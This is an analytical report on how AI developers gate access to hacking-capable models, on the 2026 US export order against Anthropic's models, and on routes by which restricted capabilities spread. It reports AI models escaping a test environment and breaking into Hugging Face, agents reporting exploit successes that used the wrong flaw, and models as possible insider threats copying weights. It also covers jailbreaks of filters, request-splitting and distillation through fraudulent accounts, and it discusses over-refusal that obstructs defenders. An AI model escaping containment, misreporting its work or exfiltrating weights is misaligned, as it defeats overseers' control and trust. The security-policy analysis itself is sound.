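Before anyone at the bank can send the request, OpenAI has to approve the bank for Daybreak Red and then for GPT-6 Cyber. It may ask what security work the bank does and how it will use the model. Anthropic is more specific about its Red Team tier. An in-house team must name its leader, show that its employer has a security programme, and provide evidence such as testers' professional certificates or a redacted report. These checks can establish that the bank exists and employs people who do this work, but not what one of those people intends to do with a particular exploit.

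The developers also check individuals. Anthropic may ask an individual applicant for a live selfie to compare with a photo ID, and it requires background checks for its two higher tiers. A background check can reveal a past conviction, but it can't detect a plan to commit a first offence or stop a criminal from using an honest employee's stolen account. To guard against account theft, OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to log in with a hardware security key, a small device that a thief would also have to steal. Anthropic relies on organisations to attest that some of these precautions are in place.

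A customer using GPT-6 Cyber through the API must also send requests from an internet address on an allowlist. This makes a stolen password much less useful to someone outside the bank. But the developer can't tell from the address where someone will later run the exploit.

Next, filters examine the request and the answer. A filter can recognise the subject but not always the intent, because an employee testing a server and one planning to steal from it could type the same words. Filters work better for activities that have few legitimate uses. Anthropic prohibits extortion and the mass destruction of data in every tier, and in a letter published by Fintable (2026), it told an applicant that ransomware development would stay blocked regardless of the applicant's status. For everything else, filters depend on the earlier checks to have admitted the right people. Users can sometimes circumvent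 filters, and they can combine the answers to requests that each look harmless.

Even if the filters let a request through, the model may refuse it. In August OpenAI tested its models on requests for advanced hacking help. GPT-5.6 Sol, its general model, completed 1.5 per cent of them with the filters on and 2.0 per cent through Daybreak Blue, which removes the filters, so the model's training was enough to stop nearly all the requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less, completed 95.0 per cent. OpenAI therefore needed a different model to give vetted users this kind of help, and it now has to protect weights that would be more useful to a thief than the public version's.

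Once the bank has its answer, the developer can keep a record of the exchange. Anthropic requires most customers in its programme to let it store their data, and by default it has people review the conversations its software flags. Logs can reveal patterns that a single request does not, such as the bank's employee repeatedly asking about other companies' servers. If the model is working as an agent, operating a computer itself, the developer can also see the commands it issues. According to The Vanguard USA, OpenAI has made GPT-6 Cyber check in more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour. But if the employee takes the exploit away and runs it by hand, the developer's log does not record how it is used.

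Reviewers have less access to some customers' data than to others'. Anthropic lets some organisations with an exemption use the programme without data retention. OpenAI allows this with GPT-6 Cyber only if the customer sets up Private Safety Processing. Banks and governments have good reasons not to want a list of their unrepaired flaws on someone else's computers, so the customers with the most sensitive systems may be among those whose use is hardest to review.

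If reviewers find misuse, the developer can withdraw access immediately. In Anthropic's system, an organisation that exceeds the number of users allowed in a higher tier automatically loses access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit. Withdrawing access prevents further requests, but users keep any exploits the model has already written.

None of these checks has to be perfect to be useful. If Anthropic approved 200 organisations for Red Team Access and each filled its 75 places, 15,000 people would have access. If one in a thousand misused it or lost control of an account, that would be 15 people. Fifteen dishonest keyholders at a plutonium store would be an emergency, but criminals already break into computers without these models, so a system that admitted 15 of them and kept out the rest could still prevent a lot of crime.

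These identity checks also protect only against dangerous users. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's own models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. No customer had asked for this, so vetting customers could not have prevented it. Controls on plutonium do not face this problem, because plutonium cannot act on its own. OpenAI included a simulation of the incident in GPT-6 Cyber's training. kv.by's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* reports that in one of OpenAI's tests, the model stayed away from forbidden targets in 99.93 per cent of cases without extra instructions and in all cases with them. The first figure means seven failures in 10,000, which matters if customers run the model many thousands of times.

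### A gate compared with a vault

A developer can usually log each use of its model and cut off a customer within seconds, while a custodian who has lost plutonium can do neither. But the developer can't take back answers the model has already sent.

An AI developer wants to provide as much access as it safely can, because a model that answers nobody is useless and earns no money. A plutonium store, by contrast, does its job well when it releases nothing. OpenAI offers Astra, which it also rates "Critical", with its standard model safeguards to customers without Daybreak approval. It relies mainly on refusals, filters and monitoring for these customers, because it can't run background checks on millions of people who want help with everyday tasks.

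Inspectors also can't draw up a material balance for a model, because answering a question uses none of it up, so there is no shortfall to find. A developer could count the exploits its model had supplied, but one that works against every Linux server matters far more than a hundred that work against an obscure photo editor.

A leaked exploit is in one respect easier to deal with than stolen plutonium. It stops working once the software's maintainers fix the flaw and every owner of an affected machine installs the fix. This disables every copy of the exploit, including copies nobody knows about. Nobody can disable stolen plutonium from a distance. But the fix does not erase what people have learned about writing exploits in general. OpenAI examined a sample of the exploits its model wrote for Linux and found ten techniques that were new to its researchers and to the outside experts they asked.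 It did not publish the details, because a technique can be used to exploit flaws nobody has found yet.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The benefit of a restricted release therefore depends on how quickly people repair the flaws. Most published numbers come from the developers, who have an interest in making their models look impressive. Anthropic said in May that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. The internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions before with an earlier Anthropic model.

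Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 6,202 vulnerabilities as serious. Specialists, most of them from six independent security firms, examined 1,752 of these and found that 90.6 per cent were real but only 62.4 per cent were serious. If the rest are similar, about 3,900 of the 6,202 are serious.

OpenAI's largest published search was of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), AI agents first picked out the code that matters for security and that an ordinary user can reach, about 7 per cent of the total. Within 12 hours they had found 2,308 possible flaws. Other agents reproduced 1,724 of these on isolated machines, and a third group wrote working exploits for 948 separate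 vulnerabilities. Each exploit lets someone who can already run programs on a machine take complete control of it. The search cost $1.2 million, or about $1,280 per vulnerability. Many criminal groups could afford that if they had the model.

The agents' own reports were not always reliable. In an early run they reported 200 successes, but human reviewers found that in 20 cases the agent had got in through a different flaw from the one it was supposed to test. OpenAI then added an independent check.

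Repairs have been much slower than discoveries in most of these searches. The table combines the figures above with OpenAI's tally for a project that helps open-source maintainers, and with the count of Firefox repairs in Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber*.

| Search | Flaws | Fixed when counted |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, one version of Firefox | 271 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, open-source projects | 530 serious flaws reported to maintainers | 75 |
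| OpenAI and partners, 65 open-source projects | 1,885 | 458 repairs accepted |
| GPT-6 Cyber, Firefox | 81 serious flaws | more than 60 |
| GPT-6 Cyber, Linux kernel | 948 | 61 |

The Linux count was taken only ten days after the search began, so it is a poor guide to the final result. Another 43 flaws had repairs waiting for approval, and people were reporting and publicly discussing 299 more. Some news reports nevertheless said that all 948 had been fixed. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* remarks that OpenAI's report reads like "guerilla marketing" and points out that not all of the flaws were new. The Indian Express reports that 588 were previously unknown, so 360, or 38 per cent, were already known to someone. OpenAI therefore can't take credit for every repair. The overlap also suggests that restricting the model does not keep its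 discoveries secret, because other people are finding many of the same flaws.

Firefox is backed by a company, Mozilla, whose staff can act on reports of flaws. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* says Mozilla has now repaired all 81 flaws that GPT-6 Cyber found in the browser. Many open-source projects depend on volunteers, and several maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly so they had time to design repairs. The serious flaws that Mythos Preview found took an average of two weeks to repair.

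By contrast, Anthropic says that business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to fix more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Those companies were repairing their own code and didn't have to wait for anyone else. The comparison is rough because the flaws may have been less serious, but it suggests that early access to a better model helps less than having someone to do the repairs. Anthropic seems to agree, since in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* it set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help maintainers.

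Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote in November that fixes were coming in faster than new reports, and that this "sounds lovely if true". But even well-staffed projects will probably have to repeat their searches for vulnerabilities. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox in the spring, and a newer model found 81 serious ones there in the autumn. Some were probably in new code, and others may have been too difficult for the earlier model to find.

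Nobody has shown that the head start reduced the number of attacks. According to ITPro, Google's threat researchers found that monthly vulnerability disclosures had more than doubled since the start of 2026, and that the number of exploited vulnerabilities was rising similarly. More disclosures could mean that defenders are finding more vulnerabilities. The increase in exploitation is more worrying, although it might have been larger if Anthropic had made Mythos Preview generally available in April.

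### The cost to defenders

Restrictions also hinder legitimate security work. Axios reported in August that many defenders were running into high refusal rates on the leading models. Defenders can apply for a less restricted tier, but approval takes two days, which is too long for someone who is dealing with a break-in and didn't apply beforehand, because they need help within minutes.

In *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, Fernholz reports that security professionals told TechCrunch that restrictions hamper their work, while criminals can use open-weight models with the refusals removed. He also describes the experience of Max Justicz, a robotics executive who looks for software flaws as a hobby. Justicz joined Daybreak Blue by uploading a photo of his driving licence. He pointed GPT-5.6 Sol at code where he had once found a bug and asked it to find others as bad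 or worse. Two hours later, the search had turned up a severe flaw that could let hackers take over servers running Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. Justicz reported the flaw, and the maintainers fixed it.

Justicz says OpenAI has since made Daybreak Blue worse at finding vulnerabilities. In a later test, Astra refused all of a set of exploit-writing tasks when used through Daybreak Blue, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 per cent of them. This is consistent with strict limits on the lower tier. OpenAI's current rules let some Blue users get fewer refusals from Astra, but only if they belong to an organisation approved for Daybreak Red, which hobbyists can't apply for.

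A photo of a driving licence is weak evidence of good intentions, because a criminal could have supplied one just as easily. But if OpenAI had demanded proof of professional work, it would have turned away the man who found the flaw. Stricter checks would exclude some criminals but also some useful amateurs, and no document reliably separates the two groups.

The companies reply that they are letting in more people as quickly as they safely can. OpenAI says it wants to "dramatically expand" Daybreak to include independent researchers and organisations of every size, because defenders have only a short time before attackers get similar tools. It has opened GPT-5.6 Cyber to every Daybreak Red customer and announced a $1 billion initiative to support people who protect critical infrastructure. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* explains that OpenAI's partner companies can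 also use the restricted models on behalf of customers, so those customers don't have to build and run their own specialised AI programmes. Anthropic admits that its filters sometimes block work it has approved, and gives customers a form to report this.

This is a reasonable answer for a large bank, which can meet the conditions and wait two weeks, but less so for amateurs and small open-source projects, who have to make do with the lower tiers. OpenAI says "thousands" of professionals take part in Daybreak, which is few compared with the number of people who look after computer systems. How much the others lose depends on how far freely available models lag behind the restricted ones. According to Lawfare, open-weight models are already extremely useful for some kinds of attack. Defenders can download them too, but they get no head start from using the same model as an attacker.

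Anthropic also at first restricted how its Mythos Preview partners could share the vulnerabilities they found. It relaxed the rules after Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Amodei to object, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. Partners may now share findings with other companies, governments, maintainers and the public. Keeping a flaw secret is useful while maintainers repair it, but it can leave other companies exposed if they use the same code and don't know about the flaw.

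Axios calls Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" because they decide which security firms and public bodies get the best tools. A company they reject may have to compete with one they accepted. Anthropic and OpenAI write most of their own admission rules, whereas a nuclear supplier generally needs a licence from its government to export a reactor, under guidelines that many countries have agreed on. The main exception is Anthropic's Specialized tier, where the US government helps review each applicant.

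## The US order restricting Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic and OpenAI normally decide who may use their restricted models, but for 18 days in June 2026 the US government made that decision for Anthropic's two newest ones. It used an export control, the kind of rule that governs sales of centrifuge parts and advanced chips. According to Lawfare, the United States had never applied one to an AI model before.

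| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on vetting advanced models before release |
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
| 26 June | The department lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI limits its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the government has approved |
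| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 |

### A voluntary framework and a compulsory letter

*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary arrangement for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use a classified test to decide which models qualify. Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got the model, and could choose those partners with officials. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

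Officials had until the start of August to set this up, and Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week after the order. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable has filters that block most requests related to hacking. Mythos has fewer filters and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing.

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and it threatened criminal and civil penalties. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) says the company had 90 minutes to comply. Bloomberg obtained the letter. Its story, reposted by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), says Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

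Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports an administration official's reasons for the order. The official said that another company had claimed it could jailbreak the model, meaning get around its safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to pause the release. That company was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps for a few weeks. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, claimed that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

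### Whether an answer is an export

Export rules mostly concern things that leave the country, but American law also covers showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. If an engineer in Ohio shows controlled blueprints to a visiting Brazilian colleague, the law treats this as an export to Brazil, known as a deemed export. The licence requirement in Lutnick's letter explicitly covered transfers "including deemed export or deemed re-export", so it applied to foreigners living in the United States, including foreign staff at Anthropic.

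Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation covering items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Under that regulation, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can impose a licence requirement through a private "is informed" letter to one company, without publishing a rule. BIS had used such letters to stop particular chip sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

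A deemed export also requires a "release" of the technology. Fable's users send text and get text back, but never see the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as releasing the model. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the government lacked this power.

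Rozenshtein nevertheless considers the government's legal framework plausible. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helps someone carry out a cyberattack might qualify. The Harvard essay adds that the government could point to distillation, in which a rival gives its own model some of another model's abilities by training it on many of that model's answers.

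These arguments could justify controls on dangerous answers or bulk querying, but they give much weaker support for stopping a British accountant from asking Fable about a spreadsheet. Rozenshtein writes that a control on the weights would fit the law best, but the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, so it would mainly have affected the company's foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to repair the safeguards.

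Legion, a legal-technology company with staff in Canada, challenged the order in court on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later.

### From a ban on foreigners to a shutdown

Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have shut out Americans traveling abroad and let in foreigners living in the United States. Many people also use a model without logging in to Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that companies build models into their own tools through an API. Anthropic then receives a request from the company's server that doesn't show the nationality of the employee who typed it.

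The shutdown is good evidence that a developer can shut users out of a gated model, since Anthropic withdrew Fable within hours even though it said the model was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. But nationality was a poor way to decide who should lose access. If Anthropic had been able to carry out the order as written, it would have cut off a British hospital's security team but not an American criminal. The order's wording also covered non-American staff at Britain's AI Security Institute, even though the institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch.

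Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, was closer to ordinary vetting. It let organisations on an approved list, and their foreign employees, use Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but came back before the filtered version, which the public could not use until 1 July. A government concerned about who uses a model can reasonably trust a few dozen infrastructure operators with a powerful one before it trusts everyone with a version whose filters are in doubt.

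HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' citizenship. If it does, it might be able to apply another order like this one only to foreigners.

### What the jailbreak produced

In its first statement, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak that amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix any flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published on the day the controls ended, reports that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

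Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outsiders agreed with it. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and told reporters he had found no risks that were absent from other public models, including Chinese ones (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). He added that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" thought the order had a factual basis. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes another researcher who had seen the findings and thought Amazon's staff were "asking questions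 normal defenders would ask AI".

The government has published no analysis to compare with this. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the department. Anthropic says the center's researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

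To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. When the filter blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it. But Opus 4.8 is one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities, and Anthropic had said that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. For the requests that caused concern, the filter seems mainly to have changed which model replies. It also made Fable refuse harmless programming requests more often.

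### Whether the order withheld anything

Restricting one supplier denies people only the advantage its product has over the next best one they can get. For the abilities in Amazon's report, that advantage was roughly zero. Stamos is right on this point, because foreigners could keep using Opus 4.8 throughout the ban or download a Chinese model.

The government may have been worried about a larger failure of Fable's filters, however. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable has the same ability behind its filters, and Amazon found a small gap in them within three days of the launch. Anthropic thinks someone will probably discover a universal jailbreak eventually, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities at once, though nobody had found one by the end of June. If the government was worried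 about that, Haiku's ability to reproduce Amazon's results is irrelevant, and the question is whether people could already get something as good as Fable with its filters defeated.

The evidence on that question is thinner. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* cites a simulated multi-step cyberattack run by Britain's AI Security Institute. GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview, the April model, completed it in three. That difference is too small to show which model is better, and neither result is much evidence about Mythos 5. Transformer also points to two Chinese models, Kimi K2.7-Code and GLM-5.2, that anyone could download within days of the ban, but it accepts that they don't prove parity with Mythos. The order may therefore have withheld a real advantage from some attackers for 18 days.

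A delay that short helps only if defenders use it. The official who spoke to Axios wanted time for the government to strengthen its defences, and the executive order had given agencies until 2 July to begin several of those measures. Lutnick lifted the controls two days before that deadline. In his letter of 26 June he credited progress in the talks with Anthropic, and the passages that journalists have quoted don't mention repairs to government computers. The controls look more like a way to make Anthropic negotiate than a way to give defenders time.

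Anthropic has since proposed that companies score each jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack still requires, and how easily other people could find the technique. Amazon's jailbreak would score very low on the first criterion. That result is convenient for Anthropic, but the criterion is the right thing to measure. An agreed scale would also have let the two sides argue about something more specific than whether Fable was a weapon.

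### One supplier or all of them

Nuclear export controls are meant to stop a buyer refused by one supplier from going to another. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group tell one another when they refuse to export a dual-use item, and they agree not to approve an essentially identical sale without first consulting the government that refused. A buyer turned down by Germany should therefore not be able to place the same order in Japan. Khan's network got around these controls, but it had to build a supply chain that made parts in Malaysia, whereas people who lost access to Fable could simply open another AI app.

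The June order applied to one American company. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, and no other country took part. The US government could have extended the order to OpenAI, but it had no authority over Moonshot, a Chinese company.

The order also treated allies the same as adversaries, even though joint controls would need the allies' help. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy for the Trump administration, found it absurd that officials would sell advanced chips to China but ban Britain from the best American models.

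The Biden administration's chip rule of January 2025, since abandoned, also covered the weights of unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 operations, according to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*. BIS would normally have approved licences for Britain, Japan and other close partners, and refused them for everyone else.

Kahn also quotes Peter Girnus, a security researcher who compared the order with American limits on exporting strong encryption in the 1990s. Those limits largely failed because programmers in other countries could write encryption software themselves. A frontier model is harder to reproduce than an encryption program because training one takes many chips. The comparison therefore understates how well a control would work if the governments of all the leading developers agreed on it, but it seems fair for a control on a single company.

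### Rules on access since June

OpenAI restricted the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol at the administration's request, without a formal order. On 26 June, it released the model to about 20 customers whom the government had approved. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that officials were choosing who got the newest models, company by company, with no law or oversight.

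The vetting framework remained voluntary, but the letter to Anthropic made it harder to refuse. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could get the next company to cooperate, he said developers had learned that BIS has "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model if they skip the voluntary process. He also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licence applications, did not have to approve the letter. Anthropic has promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*), although the executive order had disclaimed this kind of approval four weeks earlier.

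In November BIS published a rule on remote access to chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide computing power above a certain limit to companies based in China or certain other countries. The limit is 12 million points on the government's scale of processing performance. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, scores about 16,000, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 750 H100s. That is about 0.5% of the chips in the frontier training run calculated earlier, but enough for more than 90 of the eight-chip machines that can run a released model.

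The rule can affect access to models indirectly. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says it also applies when someone uses the rented chips to train or supply models for companies in the restricted countries. The new rule formally rescinds the January 2025 rule, and so appears to remove the published control on model weights. A data-centre owner can now look up how much computing power requires a licence, but a developer has to ask the government whether the June executive order covers a new model, because that test is classified.

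## How restricted capabilities become available elsewhere

Anthropic could withdraw Fable within hours because the weights had never left its servers. Withdrawing it did nothing to stop a similar capability from appearing elsewhere, which can happen in four ways. Another developer can build a comparable model, a developer can publish the weights of its own model, a company can train its model on a restricted model's answers, or someone can steal the weights. These routes can be combined. For example, a company might do most of the development itself, train its model partly on a rival's answers, and then publish the weights.

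### Building a comparable model

Independent development is the most expensive route, although followers pay much less than leaders. The chips for the frontier training run in the earlier example cost about $4.3 billion. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148.2 on an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines results from many tests. GPT-5, which OpenAI had released less than six months earlier, scored 150.0. Epoch AI estimates that training took 5.8 × 10^24 operations for Kimi K2.5 and about eleven times as many for GPT-5, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative.

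With the same chips and 100-day period as in the earlier example, training Kimi K2.5 would take about 1,700 chips, worth roughly $50 million. This figure excludes salaries and failed experiments, and part of the saving may have come from learning from other models. But many companies can raise that much money. *Red Lines* (2026), a think-tank report on Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable models, which they release with open weights.

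A data centre with 1,700 chips would draw a little over a megawatt, so it would be far harder to spot in a satellite image than one drawing 100 megawatts. Most developers announce their models anyway, because they want customers. A government can deny a developer more chips, or order a company on its own territory to stop, but the engineers will still know how they built the model.

A capability can stay restricted after a second developer builds it. If that developer also offers only gated access, two companies check customers instead of one.

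### Publishing the weights

Once a developer has paid to train a model, publishing the weights costs it very little apart from lost sales. Only someone who holds the weights can publish them. The release is easy to detect because the developer wants people to know about it, but nobody can tell what users do with the model on their own computers.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can never again monitor users, ban them, improve its filters or withdraw the model. Hendrycks and colleagues propose banning the release of weights for the most dangerous models.

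### Learning from another model's answers

Companies often use distillation, or training one model on another's answers, to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. A company can also distill a competitor's model to get around gated access. To do this, it needs a reasonably good model to start from and many accounts, but not the competitor's weights.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using Claude's outputs to train their own models. It said that together they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The first news reports included no reply from the companies.

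The same month, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions in order to collect its models' answers. DeepSeek's researchers had responded to a similar accusation in 2025 by saying that their R1 model had not learned by copying examples of reasoning from OpenAI's models, although the web pages in its training data might have included some AI-generated text.

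Outsiders can't check Anthropic's figures, because only Anthropic has the logs, and it has a commercial reason to say that its competitors succeeded by copying. But the figures suggest why this kind of copying is hard to stop. Sixteen million exchanges spread over 24,000 accounts is an average of fewer than 700 per account, which an enthusiastic customer could easily reach. To detect the copying, Anthropic would have to notice that many accounts were behaving alike.

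Distillation is also cheap. If each answer averaged 2,000 tokens and the developer charged $15 per million tokens, 16 million answers would cost about $480,000. The developer can stop the collection by closing the accounts, but whoever collected the answers keeps them and any model already trained on them.

However, distillation mostly transfers abilities that the stronger model shows in its answers. If a model refuses to write exploits, a competitor can learn a lot from it about programming but much less about exploits. This may partly explain why Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3, is weaker at hacking than at other things. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, scored Kimi K3 at 32 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of how far a model gets towards a working exploit. The leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder, whose headline suggests distillation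 as an explanation for the gap. If that is right, model safeguards not only stop individual users but also keep some abilities out of the answers that competitors can collect.

### Stealing the weights

Most of the model weights stolen or leaked so far were ones the developer had already shared with outsiders. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people had already downloaded the model. A year later, someone who worked for a customer of the French company Mistral leaked one of Mistral's models.

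Taking weights from a developer's own servers is harder and requires a break-in or a dishonest employee. The copying can be quick. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example occupies 500 GB, which a fast connection of 10 gigabits a second could carry in under seven minutes. A developer can slow the theft by limiting how much data leaves its servers. If only 5 GB a day could leave unnoticed, copying the model would take 100 days.

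Theft can take a long time to detect. US prosecutors said Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, began copying confidential files about its AI chips and data centres in May 2022. Google discovered this in December 2023, and a jury later convicted him. Those files were not model weights, but a theft of weights could go unnoticed for just as long.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research institute RAND, identified 38 distinct ways to attack a developer's weights and proposed five levels of security.

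| RAND level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | The same states' highest-priority operations |

The security standard that Anthropic adopted in May 2025 was close to the third level. It was meant to stop criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies, but it explicitly did not aim to stop the most capable states or employees with extensive access to the company's systems. RAND thought reaching the fifth level would take years of work and help from national security agencies.

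Since then, developers have also had to consider their own models as possible insider threats. A model that can escape from a test environment and break into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did in the summer of 2026, might also be able to copy weights.

A capability may spread less if a state steals the model's weights than if someone publishes them, because terrorists would gain nothing unless the state published the weights or lost control of them.

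### How long open models take to catch up

Researchers measure the lead time by taking the most capable open-weight model at some date and finding when the best closed models were about as good. The result depends on which test they use and how strictly they define "about as good".

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model it roughly matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | The best available each day | Varies | 4 months on average |
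| AISI, 70 short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, 70 short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest score and looked for the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations.

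Epoch's estimate of an average four-month lag uses a generous standard, under which an open-weight model can match a closed one despite a lower score. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released the previous November, scored 153.5. Going by these scores, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release. But its true score could have been anywhere from 148 to 159, so it might have matched a more recent model. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

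Epoch thinks even this could understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving public scores. The index also leaves out closed models without enough public results, including some of the best ones that companies hold back.

AISI tested hacking directly, using short tasks and a simulated attack. The 70 short tasks range from those a technically minded beginner could do to those for experts, and each model got five attempts at each task. The simulated attack has 32 steps on a corporate network of about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete it. The network has no defenders, so success doesn't show that a model could get through a well-guarded one. AISI also treats the comparison from these simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer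 simulations than short tasks.

In 2025 AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking, and the gap seems to have narrowed since, to 4 to 7 months. On Epoch's general index, it widened slightly from its average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. AISI warns that its figures cover only hacking, so they don't directly show how long a restriction on biological knowledge would last.

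### GLM-5.3 and the date for Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview in April 2026. If open-weight models trail it by the four to seven months that AISI found for earlier models, the first one with similar hacking abilities would appear between August and November 2026. This estimate goes further than AISI did. AISI tested models from before the jump in ability that Mythos Preview represented, and it cautioned that its results could not predict whether open-weight models would match that jump.

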